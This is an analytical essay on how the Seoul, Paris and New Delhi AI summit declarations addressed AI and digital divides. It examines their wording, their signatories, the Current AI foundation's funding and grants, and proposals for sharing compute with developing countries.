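# The Seoul Declaration's Pledge of Inclusive AI and Narrower AI Divides

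## What the Seoul texts promised

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI, a statement on AI governance, on 21 May 2024 at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. The Seoul signatories are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. One of their aims was "to bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries". The leaders added an annex on the science of AI safety, and on 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three documents.

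### How inclusivity came onto the agenda

Seoul was the second in a series of AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable models. Inclusion took up one sentence of its declaration, which was about risk. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the EU noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), more than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity", amid concern that it had shut out workers and others whom AI affects directly.

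The Korean hosts wanted the summit to cover more than safety. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Seoul, told reporters beforehand that adding innovation and inclusivity would let governments discuss AI's potential contributions as well as its threats (The Korea Times, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, 2024). President Yoon listed a deepening digital divide among the harms people feared from AI, and wanted its benefits to reach everyone regardless of income or country (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Seoul also had its own interests, as the presidential science chief, Park Sang-wook, expected leadership on AI norms to raise Korea's influence and help it become one of the world's top three AI nations (The Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office*).

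The leaders' session was small and ran online for an hour and 42 minutes, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan's prime minister sent a video message, and Australia joined only the final document. The United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended, but no low- or middle-income country signed the Declaration. China was not invited to that session. The Korea Times reported that a Chinese official would join the ministers the next day, but China is not a party to the Ministerial Statement. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda are parties, so the ministers' text has a much better claim to represent both sides of the divide.

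All of these texts are political declarations. Governments endorse them without taking on legal duties, so no parliament has to ratify them and no court can enforce them. The British government lists the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) as a "policy paper". The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a law that sets risk categories and requirements companies have to meet. A government that breaks a promise in a political declaration risks little more than its reputation, and only if outsiders can tell that it broke the promise.

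### The digital divide and the AI divide

The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that have usable internet access, devices and skills and those that don't. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are not. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Price accounts for some of this difference. A basic mobile data plan costs a median of 1.2% of national income per person worldwide and 6.1% in the least developed countries. There are also gaps within countries, with 82% of city dwellers online compared with 63% of people in rural areas.

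The AI divide is the gap in the ability to use AI, build it and help govern it. Internet access is a precondition, but a country also needs local data, digital skills and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, show that getting people online does not by itself close the gap in use. In May 2025, visits to ChatGPT per internet user were almost 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income countries. That figure covers only one product, which has little presence in China, but broader figures in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* also show a wide gap, with two in three people using AI in some rich economies and close to 5% in many poor countries.

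The gap in building AI is wider still. High-income countries hold 77% of the world's data-centre capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats the gap between large AI companies and university laboratories within rich countries as part of the same "AI R&D divide". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) links weak infrastructure to less participation in setting the rules for AI. Researchers who lack computing power and good connectivity struggle to collect and process local data, and the resulting systems underrepresent their languages and cultures.

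Morocco shows how much the two divides can differ. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, put its rate of internet use at 92.2%, the highest among the African countries they compare, and count 14 data centres there. But ordinary data centres are not AI compute. In a census covered by ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, University of Oxford researchers found 132 sites where nine large cloud providers rent out AI chips to the public. The sites were in 33 countries, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it may have missed some capacity in Morocco.

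Whether poor countries need their own AI compute is disputed. A firm in Casablanca can rent chips in Frankfurt, and several rich countries do without their own. A 2023 pilot described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found public-cloud AI compute in only 17 of the organisation's member countries. On this view, poor countries need affordable access more than they need data centres. But they have hardly taken part in this trade. The World Bank estimates that low-income countries accounted for 0% of US cloud exports in 2023 and lower-middle-income countries for 2%. Location also affects response times and determines which government has legal authority over the machines. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* takes a middle position, that developing countries can benefit without building the largest models but cannot rely on imported tools alone. The Seoul signatories defined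 neither the AI divide nor the digital divide, so a pledge to "bridge" the AI divide could mean cheap subscriptions, data centres in Africa or something in between.

### What the signatories wrote

In paragraph 5 of the Declaration, as the Australian government published it, the leaders "call for enhanced international cooperation" for several purposes, including bridging divides, protecting human rights and supporting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Because they commit only to calling for cooperation, a government fulfils the commitment by signing. The leaders do not specify who should cooperate with whom, or on what.

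Paragraph 6 is more indirect. The leaders "advocate for" policy frameworks, which should in turn "promote socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, as Mahler and colleagues point out, and language models often work poorly in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries. The leaders could have addressed this problem by offering to pay for data in some of those languages, but they did not.

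The signatories make their firmest commitment on this theme in paragraph 7: "we will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance. Computer Weekly singled this out as an advance on Bletchley in a text that otherwise mostly repeated earlier commitments. But "stakeholders" could mean foreign companies and universities as easily as the governments of poor countries, and taking part in conversations doesn't guarantee influence over the outcome. Readers can at least partly check the pledge by looking up who attended the later summits.

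The leaders refer to sharing the benefits of AI equitably only in the annex to the Declaration. At point 2.1, they recognise the role of scientific inquiry and international coordination in AI safety, "so that ultimately" the benefits are shared equitably around the globe. This wording treats fair distribution as a distant result of good safety research. The ministers were more direct. In point 3.1 they recognise that the benefits "should be shared equitably", and they mention vulnerable groups.

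Point 3.2 of the Ministerial Statement comes closest to a commitment on the divides. The ministers "are committed to promoting AI education", including through digital literacy and capacity-building, which in development policy means the training and institutions that let a country do the work itself. They present this as a contribution to bridging the divides. On joint research and talent development, "including with developing countries", they only "recognize the need" for stronger cooperation. This weaker wording covers most of what would send help abroad, and a minister can meet the commitment to AI education with a school programme at home.

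The signatories set no tests for these promises, so the last column of the table lists evidence a reader could reasonably ask for.

| Promise | Verb | Who made it | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation to bridge AI and digital divides (Declaration, 5) | "call for" | Seoul signatories | New or larger joint programmes on access, skills or compute |
| Linguistic, socio-cultural and gender diversity (Declaration, 6) | "advocate for" frameworks that "should" promote it | Seoul signatories | National policies with such provisions; money for data in neglected languages |
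| A wide range of stakeholders in governance talks (Declaration, 7) | "will actively include" | Seoul signatories | Developing countries and civil society present at later talks, with a hand in the drafting |
| Benefits shared equitably (annex, 2.1; Ministerial Statement, 3.1) | "recognize" | Seoul signatories; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | AI use and capacity growing faster in poor countries than in rich ones |
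| AI education, capacity-building and digital literacy (Ministerial Statement, 3.2) | "are committed to promoting" | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Funded courses and numbers of people trained, at home and abroad |
| Joint research and talent development with developing countries (Ministerial Statement, 3.2) | "recognize the need" | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Shared projects, fellowships and grants |

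### What is missing

On inclusion, the three documents contain no sum of money, deadline, named programme or duty to report. They do not mention connectivity or computing power, and they mention chips and data centres only once, in a passage on saving energy. In point 2.3, the ministers commit to "facilitating access to AI-related resources", which could include computing power, but they have small firms, start-ups and universities in mind, and the paragraph does not mention developing countries.

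The omission of money is unlikely to have been an oversight, because António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised the subject at the summit. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's remarks to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he asked for "global financial commitments" to help developing countries build capacity, "in particular computing power", and warned that the digital divide "cannot become the AI divide". The leaders included his concern about divides but left out his request for financial commitments.

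The Seoul texts' lack of legal force does not explain their vagueness. UN members were then negotiating another non-binding text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. In a draft from the same month, they were to commit to agreeing, "by 2030", common targets and indicators for affordable connectivity. The version adopted that September also refers to mobilising financial resources for developing countries. The Seoul leaders welcomed the Compact negotiations in paragraph 8.

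The signatories were more specific about AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. The annex is entirely about cooperation on safety science, and the steps it lists include exchanging evaluations and data sets, sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. The leaders say that they intend to "report progress" and want to develop an international network. The ministers plan to work on thresholds for severe risk and aim to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The wording ("may include", "intend", "plan") is hardly stronger than the wording on inclusion, and again there is no money, but there are institutions to do the work and a list of tasks for them. One likely reason is that Britain, the United States and Japan had already set up safety institutes by May 2024, and Yoon announced plans for a Korean one. No comparable body existed for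 the AI divides, and the signatories did not propose one.

### Is loose wording worth having?

Diplomats have reasons to leave out sums and targets. The parties to the Ministerial Statement include the United States, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Rwanda, and they acknowledge their "different domestic capacities" in the preamble. A text with sums in it would probably have had fewer signatures, and perhaps none from the countries with the most money. Agreed language can also be useful later. An official who wants to fund AI training in Kenya can cite point 3.2, and negotiators at the next summit can try to improve the existing wording. That wording had already expanded between Bletchley and Seoul, from "the digital divide" to AI and digital divides between and within countries, and both the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 addressed the theme again. Little was known,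 too, about what works. Eight months after Seoul, the *International AI Safety Report* still listed the lack of evidence on feasible solutions as a key gap in knowledge about the R&D divide, so a target for data centres set in 2024 might have been the wrong one.

The objection is that a promise worded this loosely cannot be broken. A signatory could halve its spending on digital development the day after the summit and still comply with paragraph 5. The wording also makes it difficult to credit the Declaration with any results, because it covers programmes that governments would have funded anyway as well as those the Declaration prompted. Not knowing how to narrow the gap is also a poor reason to leave out reporting, since an annual account of what each government had tried, and the results, would have been an easy way to find out.

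On balance, the objection is the stronger argument on paragraphs 5 and 6, which contain almost nothing to hold a government to. It is weaker on paragraph 7 and point 3.2, because outsiders can check attendance lists and training budgets. The ministers invited such checks when they wrote in their preamble that they would now focus on "actionable items".

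## The Paris summit of 2025: a stronger text, two refusals and a new fund

Governments next met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. The outcome was another political declaration, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which gave the divides more prominence than the Seoul Declaration had. This time, a new foundation called Current AI also opened alongside the summit, on 11 February, with $400 million in commitments. But the United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed in Seoul, refused to sign in Paris.

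### A higher priority

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full Paris text with the list of signatories. The signatories set out six main priorities, the first of which is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". In Seoul, the leaders had mentioned the divides in a single paragraph, as one of several purposes of cooperation. The Paris signatories also stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity, whereas the Seoul ministers had only recognised a need for cooperation on research and talent.

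The bigger change was a new body to do some of the work. According to the statement, "founding members have launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to address digital divides. It is meant to support technical assistance and capacity-building in several areas, including data, compute, talent and financing. The Seoul leaders had left out compute despite António Guterres's request. Guterres returned to the subject that week, saying in remarks published by the United Nations that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead.

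The wording became weaker in one respect. The Seoul leaders had written of "AI and digital divides between and within countries", but the Paris signatories refer only to "digital divides" and dropped the phrase about gaps within countries. This may not matter much, since building AI capacity is about the AI divide whatever the signatories call it. It matters more that the statement, like the Seoul texts, has no sum, target or deadline for narrowing any divide. The signatories look forward to later events, such as a summit in Kigali, "to follow up on our commitments", but they do not agree to report on those commitments.

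Safety received less attention in Paris than in Seoul. The Seoul leaders had devoted an annex to it, while the Paris signatories commend the two earlier summits in one short paragraph and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. Britain cited this in explaining why it did not sign.

### Who signed

The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other sources give different totals. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, gave 60 national governments plus the two unions, probably because it counted the unions twice. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations make commitments* gave 61 countries. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gave 57 states and several international bodies. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit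 launches platform to address digital divides* gave a total of 60 "so far", so late signatures may explain some of the differences.

Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories are on the list: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. No low- or middle-income country had signed the Seoul Declaration, but Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and seven African countries signed in Paris. The EU's 27 member states still make up nearly half of the countries on the list. The Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, are not on it.

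This is some evidence that the Seoul signatories kept their promise in paragraph 7 to include a wide range of stakeholders in talks on governance. India co-chaired the summit, a larger role than attending as a guest. It is harder to tell how much the other developing countries shaped the text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy sent to EU delegations on 7 February as the text "to be adopted", so the drafting was largely finished three days before the summit opened.

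### Why the United States and Britain refused

Washington declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He objected mainly to excessive regulation, which he said "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, complained about European laws on online content and data protection, and said that AI "must remain free from ideological bias".

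Vance addressed other countries' access to AI by saying he wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses "as they expand their own use of AI". He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the US, with American chips. Such a policy could narrow the gap in using AI, at least for countries that can afford the products, but it would preserve the gap in building it. The US government later set up an export programme along these lines. Vance also warned against cheaper suppliers. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said that partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But low prices may determine whether a poor country can have AI tools at all.

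Press reports offered a different explanation. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that the US had questioned the statement's wording, including the terms "sustainable" and "inclusive". This secondhand account deserves less weight than Vance's own words. If the reports are right, the objection had no effect on the title, which already contained both words on 7 February and kept them. The objection also would not prove opposition to helping poor countries, because "inclusive" can refer to gender equality and linguistic diversity, which the signatories also mention, as well as to the gap between rich and poor countries. An administration worried about "ideological bias" might well have been objecting to the references to gender and language.

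The British government gave its reasons on the day. Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated this almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied following the American lead. According to BusinessCloud, a spokesperson told reporters that the decision "isn't about the US" but about "our own national interest".

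Not everyone found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The complaint about security is believable, given how little the signatories wrote on the subject. The complaint about practical clarity is less so. Nine months earlier Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed a declaration that was no more practical, and on the divides was a good deal less so. (The government had changed in between, from Conservative to Labour.)

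Neither refusal appears to have been about narrowing divides. The evidence for this is fairly good for Britain, since the government said it agreed with most of the text, its stated objections were about governance and security, and it signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The American case is less certain, because there is no official list of objections and Vance's plan for AI leaves little room for a publicly funded alternative to American products. Neither government left the summit process for good, since both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

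### Who promised the money

The plan for public-interest AI became Current AI, a non-profit foundation that builds and funds open AI tools. The MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025), describes a "$400 million investment" from the French government, "other leading governments", philanthropies and companies. A second MacArthur page, *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

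France is the only government among the seven "core partners" in the release. The others are Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation to support public interest AI* (2025) identifies the AI Collaborative as part of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. American companies and foundations were therefore helping to pay for a project included in a statement that the US government would not sign.

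France is the only government, and so the only one of the eleven Seoul signatories, for which these sources give the size of a contribution to Current AI. *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI’s ‘public option’* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that France "seeded" the foundation with €100 million, about a quarter of the total. "Seeded" suggests that the money has arrived, but it is a journalist's word, not a budget entry. A news report from the launch, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, described the money as coming from "governments including France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria" as well as companies and philanthropies. The release, however, lists Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among eight governments that "committed to supporting the partnership", and gives no sum for any of them.

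The other governments did sign *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement of principles dated 11 February. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025) lists ten countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The launch release also names all of them except India as "country partners" of Current AI. Of the ten, only France and Germany had signed the Seoul Declaration.

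Unlike the Seoul Declaration and the Paris statement, the Charter sets a deadline. It commits the ten countries to "identifying our contributions and aligning on shared objectives" by 30 June 2025. A government only has to identify its contribution by then, not deliver it, and the contribution could be money, a dataset or some officials' time. The countries did not promise to publish their contributions, so a government could meet the deadline with a private letter. On 2 July, during a national AI conference in Rabat, Current AI (2025) announced that it was deepening its partnership with Morocco. Two weeks later it was advertising for its first chief executive, so any contributions that governments had identified would have reached an organisation still without a permanent head.

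The ten countries write that access to high-quality data, rather than affordable compute as people have assumed, "proves to be the main bottleneck" for public-interest AI. They favour smaller models for local needs, which require less data and compute. President Macron, by contrast, promised access to "data, infrastructures and computing power" in the launch release. The foundation's priorities are closer to the Charter. Its three areas are data, openness and accountability, not compute. This is a defensible choice because $400 million could not buy much capacity by the standards of the AI industry. But it meant that Current AI was never likely to do much about the gap in data centres, even though the Paris signatories had included compute in the platform's remit.

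### What Current AI has done with it

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after its launch. The grants totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million in commitments, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web, the projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data within their territory in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems.

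These grants match the Seoul wording better than their size suggests. The leaders had advocated policies to promote linguistic diversity without offering to pay for any, while the grants pay for data in neglected languages, presumably with some French money. More money would not automatically resolve questions of consent and ownership. Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, said that missionary translations of the Bible have become training data for some Indigenous languages before the speakers consented. She also said that none of the grantees has fully worked out who should own the data.

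The 0.8% is the share that Current AI has given away as grants, and its total spending must be higher. Granted AI, a search service for grant applicants, describes three branches of work, only one of which funds outside projects. The foundation also develops products with partners:

- Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology unit, and they unveiled it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.
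- Alpha Chat is an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled in seven weeks. It came out in Geneva in July 2026.
- The Open Source AI Gap Map is an index of freely available AI components. Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, reports that the first version covers 421 products in depth, among them 85 models and 50 datasets.

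Current AI also has an agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build shared open tools for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models don't serve. Some of the fund's money may stay in Europe, since the OECD reports that European partners in a French programme for AI projects can apply to it for funding.

Suno Sutra is the most relevant of the three products to the digital divide because it is for people who are offline. Alpha Chat is free, but its users need an internet connection. Suno Sutra is a reference design, meaning a working model for others to copy, so a farmer without internet access gains nothing until somebody manufactures the device and sells it at a price she can afford. The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma Innovation Challenge* describes a follow-up competition that builds on the design.

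Fundraising has also been slow. Current AI cited "over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web used much the same figure a year later. That is about 16% of the $2.5 billion target, with more than a quarter of the five years gone. Bdeir disputes that $3.2 million is too little to make a difference. The Next Web quotes her as saying that "scale is not always the measure", and she attributes the focus on scale to the big technology companies. She has a point about language data, where a small grant can produce the first usable dataset for a language that companies have ignored. Her answer is weaker for the foundation as a whole, which chose the $2.5 billion target itself. The divide that the Paris signatories made their first priority is also partly a question of scale, because it depends on how many people get online.

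## The New Delhi summit of 2026: wider support for voluntary access

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The declaration of 19 February has more endorsers than the Seoul Declaration and the Paris statement combined. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances projects in poor rural areas. All eleven Seoul signatories are on the list, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris statement. In general terms, the endorsers favour wider access to AI, but they only "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the summit's main document on sharing AI resources.

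Early reports gave lower totals because governments were still joining. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* reported 91 after three more had signed. The final list includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. It also includes twelve African countries, up from seven in Paris, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

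### What the endorsers agreed on access

Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers call digital infrastructure and "meaningful and affordable connectivity" prerequisites for using AI. The Seoul signatories had not mentioned connectivity. The endorsers also "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", which extends the aim to building AI as well as using it.

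The New Delhi declaration's commitments are weaker than its aims. On skills, the Seoul ministers had been "committed to promoting" AI education, whereas the New Delhi endorsers encourage international collaboration and take note of guiding principles and a playbook. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. The declaration again sets no sum of money, deadline or duty to report, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the operational details "thin".

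The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "divide", "equitable", "inclusive", "compute" or "developing countries", and it drops the Seoul references to gender and linguistic diversity. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, 13 AI developers promised in a separate set of pledges to test their systems better in underrepresented languages. They also agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their products. If the companies break those data down by country, the figures would measure the AI divide much better than web traffic does.

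News On AIR, the Indian state broadcaster's news service, made the declaration sound stronger than it is by reporting that AI's benefits "must be equitably shared across humanity". The declaration says only that AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity", a condition that almost any distribution would meet as long as everybody got something.

It is natural to suspect that the American delegation had the missing words removed, since its leader told the summit that equity was one of several "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The documents partly support this suspicion. In the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), Indian officials preparing the section on AI resources wrote of "equitable access", suggested treating these resources as "shared global Public Goods" and asked what advanced economies could do to help.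 All of that had disappeared by 10 February 2026, when EU delegations received the version in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is almost identical to the final text.

But the November paper was a discussion note, not a draft of the declaration, and it did not use the word "divide" either. India may have preferred to talk about access. *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), from the Austrian Parliament, lists an EU document of 15 January on the European Commission's plan to join talks on a declaration, but does not show when drafting began. The February version is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier draft existed, but without it outsiders cannot tell what was removed or who removed it.

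### The Charter and Maitri

In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving or rejecting it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that endorsed the Charter itself, against 92 for the declaration. Commentators have blurred the difference. McKey, in *India & the Olympics of AI*, attributes the Charter to all the declaration's signatories, and the notes to a Carnegie India podcast, *Can AI Resources Be Democratized* (Singh and Garg, 2026), describe it as "adopted" in the declaration.

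The declaration's endorsers describe the Charter as "voluntary and non-binding" and say it aims to promote access to foundational AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems. India's IT ministry, quoted in Lokmat Times, adds that the access should be "affordable". A government could support these aims without changing its laws, its budget or the price of computing time.

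The working group behind the Charter also proposed a more practical measure, a sharing platform called Maitri. The name means friendship in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the group, explained the platform at a session on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Maitri would give researchers and innovators shared access to computing power, datasets and open-source models, partly by making fuller use of existing machines. Countries could adopt whichever parts suited them.

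Garg said the platform was still "to be developed". IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit results, includes the Charter but not Maitri. Maitri was still a plan in May 2026, when the notes to Singh and Garg's podcast described what it was meant to do and gave Garg's view that the real work was only beginning.

Such a platform might make a difference without much hardware. At the same session Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, estimated that AI training and research in Africa need 2.5 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. Africa has about 125,000 hours, or 5% of that. Gitau wanted a number that governments and donors could act on, and said a UN Development Programme team in Italy had mentioned it could donate 1.5 million hours.

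The estimate is surprisingly low. One GPU running all year provides 8,760 hours, so fewer than 300 GPUs could cover the whole continent's stated need. India's public programme aims for more than 38,000. Gitau also said that the African company Cassava was installing 2,000, which could provide seven times the amount she said Africa needed. It seems likely that the estimate covers only what today's researchers could use and that demand would rise with supply. Otherwise, the shortage is much easier to fix than most people at the summit assumed.

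Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, a network of donors, doubted that countries could share compute over long distances. He pointed to delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds between India and Indonesia. Such delays matter for some real-time services, but hardly at all for training a model or processing a dataset overnight. He also objected that many countries require companies to process data within their borders, which is a harder problem to overcome.

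### How the three texts compare

| | Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| Name for the problem | "AI and digital divides between and within countries" | "digital divides" | None; the endorsers write of access to AI resources |
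| Main verb on access | "call for" cooperation | "Promoting" accessibility, as the first priority | "recognize the importance" of access; "take note of" the Charter |
| Delivery body | None | Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which became Current AI | None for compute; Maitri is a proposal outside the declaration |
| Seoul signatories on board | All eleven | Nine, without the UK and the US | All eleven |

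The declaration with the broadest support commits its endorsers to the least on access. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration because its frameworks are voluntary and non-binding. That can only be part of the explanation, since the Paris statement was not legally binding either. In New Delhi, the endorsers also left out the language of inclusion and did not launch a publicly funded body that might compete with American products. These differences from Paris fit Washington's stated views better, although no official has confirmed that they were decisive.

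Britain's change of position is harder to explain. The endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", which may have met one of Britain's objections to the Paris text. But Britain had also complained of a lack of practical clarity on global governance, and the New Delhi declaration has less of that clarity than the Paris text.

*The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, welcomes rival powers' endorsement of the same document. That endorsement has some diplomatic value, and the document gives officials in 90 countries agreed language on affordable access. Reaching that agreement required a text that no government would find difficult to comply with.

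### The American offer

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, led the US delegation. Kratsios (2026) was blunter about the divide than the declaration, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that developing countries were "falling behind developed economies" at a turning point for the technology. He named two barriers they face in addition to those in rich countries. One is finance for data centres, chips and power, and the other is a shortage of the technical skill needed to use AI tools well.

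He proposed American technology as the remedy. He argued that no country can build everything itself, so governments should adopt the best available components now while their own companies develop alternatives. He said they should not look to international institutions for help, declaring, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He thought a focus on speculative risks favoured established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

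The main instrument is the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of US chips, cloud services and models that partner countries can build on. In the speech and in The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the administration announced several support measures:

- A National Champions Initiative will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages.
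- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers with technical skills to help partners use AI in public services.
- The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adoption, and the Export-Import Bank and other US agencies have new financing programmes.
- A standards initiative will promote secure AI agents that work with one another.

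These measures fit the diagnosis, since loans and other finance address the first barrier and volunteers address the second. But the administration gave no funding amounts, volunteer numbers or dates. Some of the finance also promotes American exports. The Export-Import Bank exists to help foreigners buy American goods, and another agency on the White House list, the Small Business Administration, serves small firms in the United States. A data centre in Nairobi would still narrow the gap in compute whatever the lender's motives, provided Kenya could afford the repayments and the electricity.

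Kratsios also said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, could therefore still have up to a quarter of the users.

### Public infrastructure or diffusion

Indian officials proposed an approach closer to a public utility. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2025), a white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, defines the goal as making compute, datasets and models available and affordable to a wide set of users. It states that a few global firms and urban hubs now hold most of these resources. Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, officials in India's AI programme, argued that wider access would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion'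 of technology*.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends an AI version of UPI, the shared Indian system that lets people make instant payments between different banks and apps. The comparison suits some AI resources better than others. Once a dataset or an open model exists, an extra user costs almost nothing. An hour on a GPU goes to one job at a time, and somebody has to pay for the chip and the power. A public system could therefore give away data and models quite cheaply, but it would have to ration compute or subsidise it. (Garg preferred the term "intelligent prioritization".)

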